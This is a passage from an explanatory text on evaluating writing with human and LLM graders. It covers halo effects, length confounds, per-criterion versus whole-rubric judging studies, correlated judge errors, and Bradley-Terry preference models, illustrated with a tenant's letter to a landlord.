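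The raters were not randomly assigned to groups, and all the essays answered one prompt. A task on which the traits diverge might produce more than two factors.

### Essay length as a common cause

Scores on two criteria can also correlate because both follow a third property of the text, such as its length. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) studied 930 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, half on each of two topics. Each essay had a holistic score and separate scores for development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. These six scores correlated with the holistic score at 0.72 to 0.90. Word count correlated with the holistic score at 0.89 on one topic and 0.90 on the other, about as strongly as the best of the six criteria.

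The researchers then calculated *partial correlations*, which measure how far two scores still move together among essays of similar length. For scores x and y and length z, the basic formula is

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

On the first topic, scores for development and organisation correlated at 0.84 with each other. They correlated with length at 0.88 and 0.80 respectively, so their partial correlation controlling for length is about 0.48. Lee and colleagues also allowed for a curved relation with length, which lowered the partial correlation to 0.39.

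| Pair of scores | Correlation (topic 1, topic 2) | With length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic and development | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Holistic and grammar | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.47, 0.55 |
| Development and organisation | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.39, 0.25 |
| Sentence variety and grammar | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.67, 0.69 |

Lee and colleagues attributed the high correlations among the scores largely to length. Raters weren't necessarily rewarding length itself, since a fluent writer would usually have written more in the thirty minutes allowed, and nobody can develop an idea in two sentences. Adjusting the scores for length therefore removes some real differences in quality along with any bias. Length is a poorer sign of ability in model outputs, because a model can produce 500 words as easily as 50. Response B has 67 words and Response A has 21, and a judge might rate B more polite, more complete and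 better organised for that reason alone.

For most of the essays, one set of raters scored development and organisation, and another scored the four language criteria. Development and vocabulary still correlated at 0.85 and 0.82, so raters can't have produced this by carrying over their own earlier scores.

The variances and covariances that Lee and colleagues report can also be used to check for a halo effect in individual raters. When one rater scored an essay higher than the other did on grammar, the same rater tended to score it higher on sentence variety too. These rater errors correlated at about 0.45 on the first topic and 0.37 on the second. For development and organisation the errors hardly correlated (−0.03 and 0.09), although the researchers estimated the underlying correlation between those two criteria at 0.99 and 0.95. Whatever made development and organisation scores rise and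 fall together therefore affected both raters alike. Adding a second rater can average out one person's quirks, but it can't remove a response to length that both raters share.

### Texts altered in one respect

An experimenter can separate qualities that really are correlated by changing one quality of a text and leaving the rest alone. If scores on the other criteria also change, the changed quality is affecting how the grader scores them.

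Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, made two versions of four essays by learners of English, two strong and two weak. One version of each essay had one spelling or punctuation error per hundred words and the other had seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers scored the essays holistically and on seven analytic scales, six of which covered matters that spelling should not affect, such as vocabulary and support for arguments. The versions with more errors scored lower on almost all the scales. In a second study, teachers who had read a warning about this bias showed less of it.

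These teachers scored spelling along with everything else, so their low opinion of the spelling could have carried over to their other scores. Jansen and colleagues describe earlier experiments that avoided this problem by having graders give a history essay a single score, for content alone (Scannell and Marshall, 1966; Marshall, 1967). Versions with more than three spelling errors per hundred words still got lower marks than cleaner ones, so the content score partly measured spelling.

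A developer can run the same kind of test on the landlord letter by writing courteous and curt versions, each with and without a repair date. The developer asks the judge only whether the letter requests a repair this week. Suppose the judge answers yes for 5 of 100 curt letters with no date and for 20 of 100 courteous letters with no date. The 15-point difference is an effect of courtesy on the deadline score.

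The versions should differ only in greetings, thanks and similar phrases that don't change the request. "Whenever it suits you" is courteous, but it also removes the deadline, so a judge is right to mark the letter down for it. Length needs its own control, perhaps a curt letter padded with dull facts about the boiler.

### What a separate request can remove

When an LLM judge scores several criteria in one answer, each score it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. Per-criterion judging keeps the other scores out of that text. Rao and Callison-Burch support this method by citing the research on human raters and papers by Stureborg and colleagues (2024), Hu and colleagues (2024) and Feuer and colleagues (2025) on related effects in LLM judges. The experiments in the next section address how much accuracy per-criterion judging gains over whole-rubric judging.

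The judge still reads the whole letter, though, and studies of human graders suggest that much of the halo effect could remain. Graders in the content-only experiments gave no other score that could influence their content score, but spelling still affected it. The scores from Lai and colleagues' single-trait raters also still shared a general factor, though some of it probably reflected real correlation between the traits.

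There is less evidence than one might expect on the effect of earlier scores alone. In *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011), teachers scored 257 school papers on six-point scales. The average holistic score was 2.77 when it came before the analytic scores, 3.00 when it came after them, and 2.79 from teachers who gave no analytic scores. One teacher who scored holistically first said, "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match." But the teachers who began with the analytic scores also averaged 3.22 for ideas, compared with 2.88 from teachers who gave only analytic scores. Neither group had given a holistic score at that point, so order can't easily explain the difference. The analytic-first group had only six teachers, who may have been lenient, although their scores for conventions were no higher than anyone else's.

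With an LLM judge, the developer can easily separate the two routes by having it grade the altered letters twice, once scoring courtesy and then the deadline, and once scoring only the deadline. If courtesy raises the deadline verdicts by 15 points the first time and 9 the second, about 6 points came from the presence of the other criterion and its score, and 9 from the letter itself.

To reduce the part that comes from the letter, the developer can stop the judge from seeing the courtesy. The developer first asks a model to copy out every sentence that asks the landlord to do something, then uses a second request to have only those sentences scored. For Response B, the second judge would see little more than "I would be very grateful if you could have it repaired", which sets no date. This works for criteria that depend on a sentence or two. It can't work for organisation or tone, which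 depend on the whole text, and the model may miss a sentence when copying. Human graders can't set aside what they have read so completely. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, on admissions to a course in occupational therapy, recommends scoring one component for all applicants before starting on the next, so that a grader at least gives one person's scores some time apart.

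Rao and Callison-Burch's results also show why agreement among judges can't replace these tests. They compared two classifiers that return only probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges that scored one criterion at a time. Among Jev and the three LLM judges, weighted kappa on essays by language learners averaged 0.38 between two judges but only 0.18 between a judge and the human scores. On a set of chatbot replies, the averages were 0.66 and 0.31. Halo is only one possible reason the judges agreed more with each other than with humans. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, all four judges were harsher on average than the human raters, which lowers weighted kappa even if judges and humans rank the texts identically. The human scores also contain errors.

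Agreement with human scores can mislead too. One set of answers to Reddit questions included some by users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT wrote the answer matched the human scores 68.1% of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better or worse. The judges may have assessed each criterion properly, but a judge that merely recognised ChatGPT's style would have been about as accurate, so accuracy on this set doesn't show which they did.

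### Criteria that are too narrow

Narrow criteria with visible evidence seem to resist halo best. Conventions contributed least to the halo in the study by Lai and colleagues and were the one trait that scoring order left alone in Singer and LeMahieu's. Mechanics had the lowest correlations with the holistic score in the TOEFL study. A rater can point to a misspelt word, whereas "voice" leaves room for almost any favourable impression. (Spelling can still be a source of halo for other criteria, as the trainee teachers showed.)

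It is tempting, then, to replace "presses the landlord to commit to a repair this week" with "names a day this week for the repair". Graders would rarely disagree about that, and courtesy would hardly affect their verdicts. But consider Response E:

> The heating in my flat has stopped working. If you happen to be nearby on Thursday, perhaps you could repair it, but please don't go to any trouble.

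Response E passes because it names a day, while Response A fails because it asks the landlord to name one. The graders have applied the criterion correctly but ranked the two letters in the wrong order. Under the four-level guide, A correctly gets a 4, but so does E, because the top level describes a request for a particular day and leaves out how easily the landlord could ignore it.

Suppose an experienced letting agent reads 100 letters and says which would get a commitment from a landlord who delays. The made-up results are:

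| | Names a day | Names no day |
|---|---|---|
| Would get a commitment | 35 | 15 |
| Would not | 10 | 40 |

Two graders who check for a named day agree on every letter, so their kappa is 1. Their verdicts match the agent's on 75 letters, and chance would produce 50 matches, so their kappa with the agent is 0.5. More graders, better training and separate requests would not change that figure, because both graders already apply the criterion correctly. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, the model would probably write more letters like E.

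Measurement specialists say that a score affected by courtesy has *construct-irrelevant variance*, and that a score that ignores half of what makes a request effective has *construct underrepresentation*. Correcting one fault can expose the other. A grader who marks E down for seeming feeble, even though it names a day, breaks the rule but gives the tenant a more useful score. Once the developer has trained graders not to do this, or has sent the judge only the relevant sentence with strict instructions, only the wording of the criterion can keep E from getting full marks.

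The developer should read the 25 letters on which the graders and the agent differ before rewriting the criterion. The 15 effective letters with no named day would show that asking the landlord to choose a day should count. In the 10 that name a day and would still fail, the developer would look for phrases like "please don't go to any trouble", and could add that the letter must not tell the landlord he is free to ignore the request. A grader can still check that requirement by pointing to words in the letter, which isn't possible with "presses the landlord".

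## Experiments with language models as graders

Suppose a developer has chosen a few checkable criteria for the landlord letter, such as a request for a particular day and no phrase that invites the landlord to ignore it. An LLM judge can check them all in one request, check each in a separate request, or skip them and give one overall verdict. In experiments published in 2026, separate requests sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did worse than a single overall question, although one would expect them to be more accurate because they stop the verdict on courtesy from influencing the verdict on the deadline. The researchers used different judges, compared the verdicts with different kinds of human judgement and measured agreement in different ways, and these choices explain much of the difference in results.

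### Errors in an answer and omissions from it

A popular way to make a judge more careful is to have it split an answer into separate claims and check each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this helps when the judge has a reference answer to check against. The judge labeled each candidate answer as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

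Zhang wrote four prompts, each for a single request:

- *Claims in the answer*: split the candidate into claims and look for each one in the reference.
- *Claims in the reference*: split the reference into claims and see whether the candidate covers each one.
- *Both*: do the two checks together.
- *Holistic*: judge the candidate for correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, without splitting it.

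The questions came from three existing datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a misconception, ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. Zhang paired each question with two candidates, which made 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference, and the other was a wrong answer in TruthfulQA and the first half of the expected answers in ASQA and QAMPARI.

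On ASQA, the judges gave the right label this often:

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | not run |
| Claims in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | not run |

The judges scored 7.25 to 15.5 points higher with the holistic prompt than when they split the answer into claims and checked those. Two of the judges scored little more than 50% when they split the answer. A judge that called every candidate "supported" would have scored 50%, because half of the candidates were copies. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, 46.5% with the holistic prompt, and 87% when it split the reference.

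For example, one question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, construction started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. When told to check the answer's claims, Opus 4.6 called it "supported", because the reference confirms its only claim. When told to check the reference's claims, Opus 4.6 called the answer "partially supported", because it covers only one of the two. Opus 4.6 also chose "partially supported" under the holistic prompt, and listed the date of the arch as missing.

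Response B would pass the same kind of check, because nothing in it is false and a judge checking each sentence would have no reason to notice the missing repair date. A rubric for the letter is more like Zhang's list of reference claims, since it lists what the letter needs. The ASQA result is therefore evidence against checking only what a response contains, not against grading by criteria.

On TruthfulQA, where the fault is in the answer itself, checking the answer's claims did at least as well as the holistic prompt for all four judges, and significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. For example, one candidate answers that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference says that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labelled this unsupported when it checked the claim, but partially supported under the holistic prompt. On QAMPARI, the holistic prompt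 was right at least 99% of the time, probably because a list with half its items missing is easy to spot. Splitting the reference was about as accurate there but used 63–69% more tokens, compared with 28–29% more on ASQA.

The holistic prompt asked the grader to consider completeness, but the main prompt for checking the answer's claims did not. Zhang tested a version of the claim-checking prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness" on 50 ASQA rows. Opus 4.6 scored 78% with it, the same as before, and between 88% and 94% with three wordings of the holistic prompt. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few rows, but the missing word doesn't seem to account for all of it.

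All four prompts also asked for the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that followed that order without reasoning first chose a label before writing down any claims. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about the effect of telling a judge what to look for than about the effect of having it work through a list.

The ranking also depends on whether an incomplete answer deserves a lower label. Zhang labelled 60 of the rows by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers that Zhang considered correct though not exhaustive. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date it passed. Against Zhang's labels, checking the answer's claims was the most accurate method for each of three judges, with 54 or 55 of the 60 right, and checking the reference's claims was the least accurate, with 50 to 52. The differences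 are only a few rows, and the labels came from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the results show that a judge's measured accuracy can depend on whether the label means "contains no errors" or "leaves nothing out".

### One request per criterion or one per response

Rao and Callison-Burch compared per-criterion and whole-rubric judging more directly, using the same judges and criteria for both. They had 1,021 human-labeled responses from nine sets, including chemistry answers, learners' essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fast and cheap models that were current in September 2026, and each gave 5,003 verdicts.

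Three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons. Whole-rubric judging was more accurate in 13, per-criterion judging in 11, and they tied in 3. Only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both favoured whole-rubric judging, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English.

| Judge | Change in accuracy with whole-rubric judging | The same without ELLIPSE | Cost of per-criterion judging relative to whole-rubric |
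|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 | 1.82 times |
| Gemini | +1.4 points | −0.7 | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek | +0.3 points | +1.2 | 1.23 times |

Without ELLIPSE, none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. The two methods still gave different verdicts in 24.3% of cases for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, because repeating identical whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the responses changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts, respectively. The rest probably reflects the method, although the two sets of runs were eight days apart and the vendors may have updated the models in between. About as many verdicts changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

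One of the nine sets came from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark that grades chatbots' replies about health against written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judges with the majority view of physician raters on 406 yes-or-no verdicts across 200 replies. Scoring one criterion at a time, Luna matched the physicians on 70.4% of the verdicts, DeepSeek on 76.4% and Gemini on 79.6%. Judging all of a reply's criteria together changed these figures by at most half a percentage point. But each reply had only about two criteria, so judging them together was not very different from judging them separately. HealthBench's developers had also refined the criteria to suit their own LLM grader, which may make them easier for other judges to apply than criteria never tested on a model.

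Per-criterion judging took 4.9 times as many requests, but Luna's cost rose only from $1.01 to $1.84 and Gemini's from $11.52 to $20.59. On dialogues with ten criteria each, Gemini cost about 2.5 times as much for ten times the requests. Costs rose less than the number of requests because most of the money paid for the judges' output, including their hidden reasoning, and they write something about every criterion under either method. Luna and DeepSeek also benefited from *prompt caching*, a discount for requests that begin with the same text as an earlier one.

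The discount could have been larger, but each request placed the criterion before the response, so the cache could reuse only the fixed instructions at the start. Luna therefore read the same essay at full price for each criterion. Placing the response before the criterion would probably save more, particularly with long responses.

### Two judges from 2024

Separate requests made a much larger difference for Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both released in 2024, and measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every pair of responses:

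tau = (pairs that judge and human put in the same order − pairs they put in opposite orders) / all pairs

The version they used also adjusts for ties. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

Part of the data came from InfoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions. Three experts had scored 250 outputs overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each output met the separate parts of its instruction.

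| What the judge gave | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three examples in the prompt | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no answers, one question per request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no answers, all questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

When the judges received all the questions at once, they tended strongly to answer "yes". When they received each question in a separate request, their answers were closer to the experts'. The overall scores can't be compared directly with the yes-or-no answers, because each row measures agreement with the experts' judgments under the same method.

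The effect was smaller on school essays. Huynh and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 combinations of topic and criterion. Separate requests did significantly better on 11 of these with Llama, and never significantly worse. With GPT-4o, they did significantly better on 6 and significantly worse on 4. No difference in tau was larger than 0.06.

Agreement also fell and then rose again down the list of criteria. On one topic, when GPT-4o graded the criteria together in a single request, its tau was 0.696 for content, 0.677 for keeping to the task, 0.595 for language and 0.652 for narrative quality. The researchers suggest that the order of the criteria may have had an effect. However, language also had the lowest tau when each criterion had its own request, at 0.627 compared with 0.673 for content. Part of the dip was therefore probably because GPT-4o and the raters judged language differently,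 regardless of its place in the list.

Example essays made more difference to GPT-4o than separate requests did. When the separate requests also included extra context and three scored essays (one strong, one middling, one weak), GPT-4o's agreement rose on all 13 combinations. For word choice on one topic, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Lloyd-Jones recommended sample papers for human scorers for a similar reason. Llama gained less, and most of its results on one topic got worse. On InfoBench, the examples used different questions from the ones the judge had to answer, and they helped neither judge with the yes-or-no questions.

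Rao and Callison-Burch may have found so little benefit from separate requests partly because their judges reason before they answer. Such a judge can work through the criteria one by one before it gives any verdict, which GPT-4o could not do when it had to answer at once. But Rao and Callison-Burch never ran their judges with reasoning switched off, and their tasks also differed from those given to GPT-4o. Running one of the newer judges on the InfoBench questions with and without reasoning would be a better test.

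### Harsh judges and inaccurate ones

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, concluded that models agree with people better on overall scores than on separate traits. Their best judge, again Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 on overall scores for American school essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection, but averaged only 0.32 across six traits on ELLIPSE. The essays, raters and scales all differed, so any of these could explain the gap. We can use the published figures to examine one cause more closely, the judge's very harsh scoring on ELLIPSE.

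In weighted kappa, the squared difference expected by chance has three parts:

chance squared difference = variance of human scores + variance of judge's scores + (difference between their means)²

For grammar, the judge scored 1.04 points lower than the humans on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviations were 0.69 for the human scores and 0.54 for the judge's. The mean squared difference between human and judge scores expected by chance is therefore about 1.85, and the reported kappa of 0.203 implies an observed value of about 1.47. Adding 1.04 to every judge score would lower both values by 1.08, to 0.77 and 0.39, and raise kappa to 0.49.

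| ELLIPSE trait | Judge's average offset | Reported kappa | Kappa with the offset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Correcting for the judge's harshness raises the average from 0.32 to about 0.50. It barely changes the 0.60 for overall scores, where the judge was hardly harsh at all, so it removes roughly two-thirds of the gap. (The corrected values are approximate because Kucia and colleagues averaged their results over two parts of each dataset.) The correction would help much less in a third collection, DREsS, where the judge's kappa was 0.39 for both content and organisation and would rise by only about 0.01 or 0.02. On those criteria, the judge and the raters disagreed about which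 essays were better.

A constant offset is easy to correct. After this correction, the differences between the judge's grammar scores and the human ones have a standard deviation of about 0.63, so having people mark 50 essays would be enough to estimate the offset with a standard error of about 0.09.

The calculation also changes the meaning of another result. Kucia and colleagues compared a prompt that only named the traits with one that fully described every level. The descriptions improved overall scoring but usually worsened trait scoring, and the researchers suggest that long instructions about several traits interfere with one another. For cohesion, kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.41. But the descriptions also made the judge harsher, moving the offset from −0.12 to −0.55, and with the offsets removed both prompts give a kappa of about 0.58. The judge seems to have been equally good at telling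 cohesive essays from incoherent ones with either prompt. Across the six traits, the correction shrinks the short prompt's average advantage from 0.09 to about 0.03.

Harshness may also explain why Rao and Callison-Burch found whole-rubric judging better on ELLIPSE and almost nowhere else. Luna marked the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters when it scored one criterion at a time, and 1.05 levels below when it saw the whole rubric. With the whole rubric, its exact agreement with the raters rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Seeing all six criteria together may have pulled the scores towards each other, as a halo effect would. That would bring a very harsh score closer to the human one and push a nearly correct score further away. If so, whole-rubric judging was more accurate on these essays partly because the halo effect offset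 Luna's harshness.

Whether a study detects any of this depends on its measure. Exact agreement and weighted kappa both fall when a judge marks every response one level too low, but Kendall's tau doesn't change because the order of the responses stays the same. Huynh and colleagues could therefore have found that separate requests ranked essays better even if those requests had made the judge harsher.

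### Matching an expert's overall grade

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods that each produce one score per response. It tested them with five models on argumentative essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set for detecting harmful replies, all of which expert graders had scored. In the *single-rubric* method, the judge applies one complete rubric, which may well contain several criteria, so this differs from single-criterion grading. The alternatives included a list-of-items method and *criteria decomposition*, which breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria.

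The single-rubric method came closest to the experts. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with simple baseline graders. The list of items gave no consistent advantage, but it may help small models or tasks with many itemised criteria. Decomposition did consistently worse than the simpler methods. In several cases the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost, but the human comparison was a small pilot. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend the single rubric as the default.

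This result isn't necessarily evidence against judging criteria separately, because the comparison was with an expert's score for the whole response. After a judge answers ten small questions, someone must still decide how to combine the answers into a score. In the three-criterion checklist for the landlord letter, every verdict was correct, but equal weights gave Responses A and B the same total. If an expert preferred A, the checklist would have failed to reproduce that preference.

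In the InfoBench data, the same three experts gave both the overall scores and the yes-or-no answers. Huynh and colleagues ranked the outputs by the share of questions answered "yes" and compared that ranking with the experts' overall scores. Tau was only 0.53 to 0.55. GPT-4o reached 0.536 when asked for an overall score, and 0.585 after seeing three examples. Asking a judge for an overall score can therefore match the experts' overall scores better than adding up yes-or-no answers, even if the judge answers every question exactly as the experts did.

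Rao and Callison-Burch avoided this problem by comparing each verdict with a human verdict on the same criterion, and they found that the choice of method made little difference. The two results are compatible because breaking a grade into criteria can leave each verdict as accurate as before and still produce a total that matches an expert's grade less well. Choosing weights that best reproduce a sample of the experts' scores should recover some of the loss, but this is only worth doing if the developer wants the expert's overall grade. A developer who wants to know whether letters set a deadline doesn't need the deadline score to match anyone's general opinion of the letter.

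### Differences no larger than a change of wording

Some of the gaps between methods are no larger than the effect of rewording a prompt. Zhang's three versions of the holistic prompt ranged from 88% to 94% on the same 50 rows, though their instructions were much the same. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a judge for sensitivity to prompt wording before comparing it with people.

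*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of an exam question. Here the response takes the place of the pupil, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. For each wording, the model estimates the probability that the judge gives a response at least the score k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

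The quality of the response, q, is the same for all wordings of the prompt. For each wording, a measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, and b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of reaching the score k. For example, if a letter has q = 1 and the prompt has a = 2 and b = 0.5 for a score of 3, the letter has a 0.73 probability of getting at least a 3. If a typing error in the prompt raises b to 1.5, the same letter's probability falls to 0.27.

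Choi and colleagues made three altered copies of each prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They applied the method to seven judges, using ratings on criteria such as coherence and groundedness. For a judge to pass, the range of quality among responses that receive the same score must vary by less than 10% between versions of the prompt. At least 70% of the variance in estimated quality must also come from differences between the responses rather than from uncertainty in the estimates.

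The quality q comes from the judge's own scores, so a judge that always mistakes courtesy for firmness could meet both conditions. The altered prompts also add only surface noise. Choi and colleagues treat a reordered rubric or a differently framed task as a new instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, a developer who switches from whole-rubric to per-criterion judging should repeat the checks, even if the wording of the criteria stays the same.

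### Judges that make the same mistakes

One way to compensate for an unreliable judge is to use several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If they are always wrong about the same responses, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, so paying for the two extra judges does not improve accuracy.

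Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges' errors overlap heavily. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. To see whether they also shared their worst errors, the researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts that Jev, one of their two probability-only classifiers, gave most confidently in each of these sets. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on the same items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half would have done so. When the researchers used the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 47.9% expected if the errors were independent.

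When the researchers replaced each LLM judge with a larger, more expensive model from the same vendor, 94.8% of the verdicts still repeated Jev's errors. With whole-rubric judging, the share was 96.8%. Neither method can prevent two judges from misreading a criterion in the same way. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the best one.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible. In the six of the seven sets that had several human raters, the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The label was then the rounded average of their scores, so a judge could miss it while agreeing with one of the raters. Huynh and colleagues found that their judges matched the experts' overall scores on InfoBench significantly better when all three experts had given the same score. Unstated conventions may also cause errors.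 Raters who mark learners' essays may share a sense of what deserves a 4, and a judge that has only the written criterion will tend to be stricter. Every judge would then make the same mistake, even if each had applied the written criterion correctly.

Developers commonly save money by having several LLM judges score every letter and sending people only the letters on which the judges disagree. This would miss most of the errors that the judges share, since the judges agree on those letters. People should therefore also check a random sample of the letters on which all the judges agree.

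## What an overall preference measures

People who check an LLM judge's verdicts often have no criteria to apply and give only an overall preference. Each record contains the prompt, the two responses and a label for the chosen one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that people often find such choices far easier than giving calibrated scores.

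The label doesn't record the grader's reasons or how much better the chosen response seemed. Response B wins if 60 graders choose it because they slightly prefer its tone and 40 choose Response A because B would leave the tenant in the cold for another fortnight. The votes also don't show whether either letter is good, so Brown's worry that the top papers might all be bad applies here too. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues complain that overall judgements often reduce many qualities to one coarse signal.

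A choice also gives no evidence of how much the grader values a property that both responses share. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the properties that differ between paired responses, from its *expressed preferences*, the properties that predict which response people choose. If both letters in every pair ask for a repair date, the choices can't show whether the graders care about dates.

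### From choices to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model, published by Bradley and Terry in 1952, turns choices into scores. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

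The model assumes that one scale orders all the responses to a prompt. It also assumes that the rates at which graders choose A over B and B over C determine the rate at which they choose A over C. If the first two rates are both 73%, the model predicts that graders will choose A over C 88% of the time, but real graders may choose A more or less often than that.

### Three graders and a cycle

Three graders rank three responses. Response A is curt, Response B is gracious, and Response C claims that the tenant's daughter is in hospital. The first grader wants a letter that sticks to the facts the user supplied. B adds compliments and C invents an illness, so this grader ranks them A, B, C. The second wants a letter that sounds personal and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants as much pressure on the landlord as possible and ranks them C, A, B.

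| What the grader wants | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's facts | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| A personal letter | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Pressure | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Even when each grader is consistent, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a *Condorcet cycle*. No single scale can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

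If the graders compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three letters the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the graders split two to one on each. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no single scale fits the choices, the fitted model gives the closest probabilities that do fit one, with more weight on pairs that graders compared more often. If the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of A and B as of either other pair, the fitted order becomes A, C, B. The model then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although two of the three graders prefer C.

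Liu and colleagues also prove that, with at least three graders, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their proof assumes that every ranking has some chance of occurring, but nearly all real graders would put gibberish last. A cycle somewhere among hundreds of responses may also not affect the order of the best ones.

One grader's choices can form a cycle too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, for every model and dataset tested, language models' choices were more intransitive than random noise around one ranking could produce. Preference labels from an LLM judge may therefore not fit a single scale either.

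Some preference models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that gives each response several numbers instead of one. In a simplified picture, the three letters are evenly spaced around a circle, and each beats the next one clockwise. This reproduces the majority's choices, but it can't identify a best letter because the majority has none.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

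Each of the three graders judges by a different property, so the majority chooses whichever letter wins on two of the three properties, a standard none of the graders holds. The first grader would never choose a letter with an invented illness over one that keeps to the facts, but the majority does when it prefers C to A.

Most graders weigh several properties at once without stating the weights, as in the earlier model of firmness and courtesy. Pooling their choices mixes these weights, and the result is easy to misread. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the differences between graders are not recorded, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a response's average probability of beating each alternative.

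A Borda count can rank one letter above another even when most graders prefer the other. Suppose 100 graders compare A, B and two stiff letters that set no date. Sixty graders want a date, so they rank A first, B second and the stiff letters last. The other forty find A too curt, so they rank B first, the stiff letters next and A last. A beats each other letter 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats the stiff letters, so its count is 0.8. If graders compare all pairs equally often, the model scores B above A, although 60 of the 100 graders prefer A to B. Without the stiff letters, A would score higher than B.

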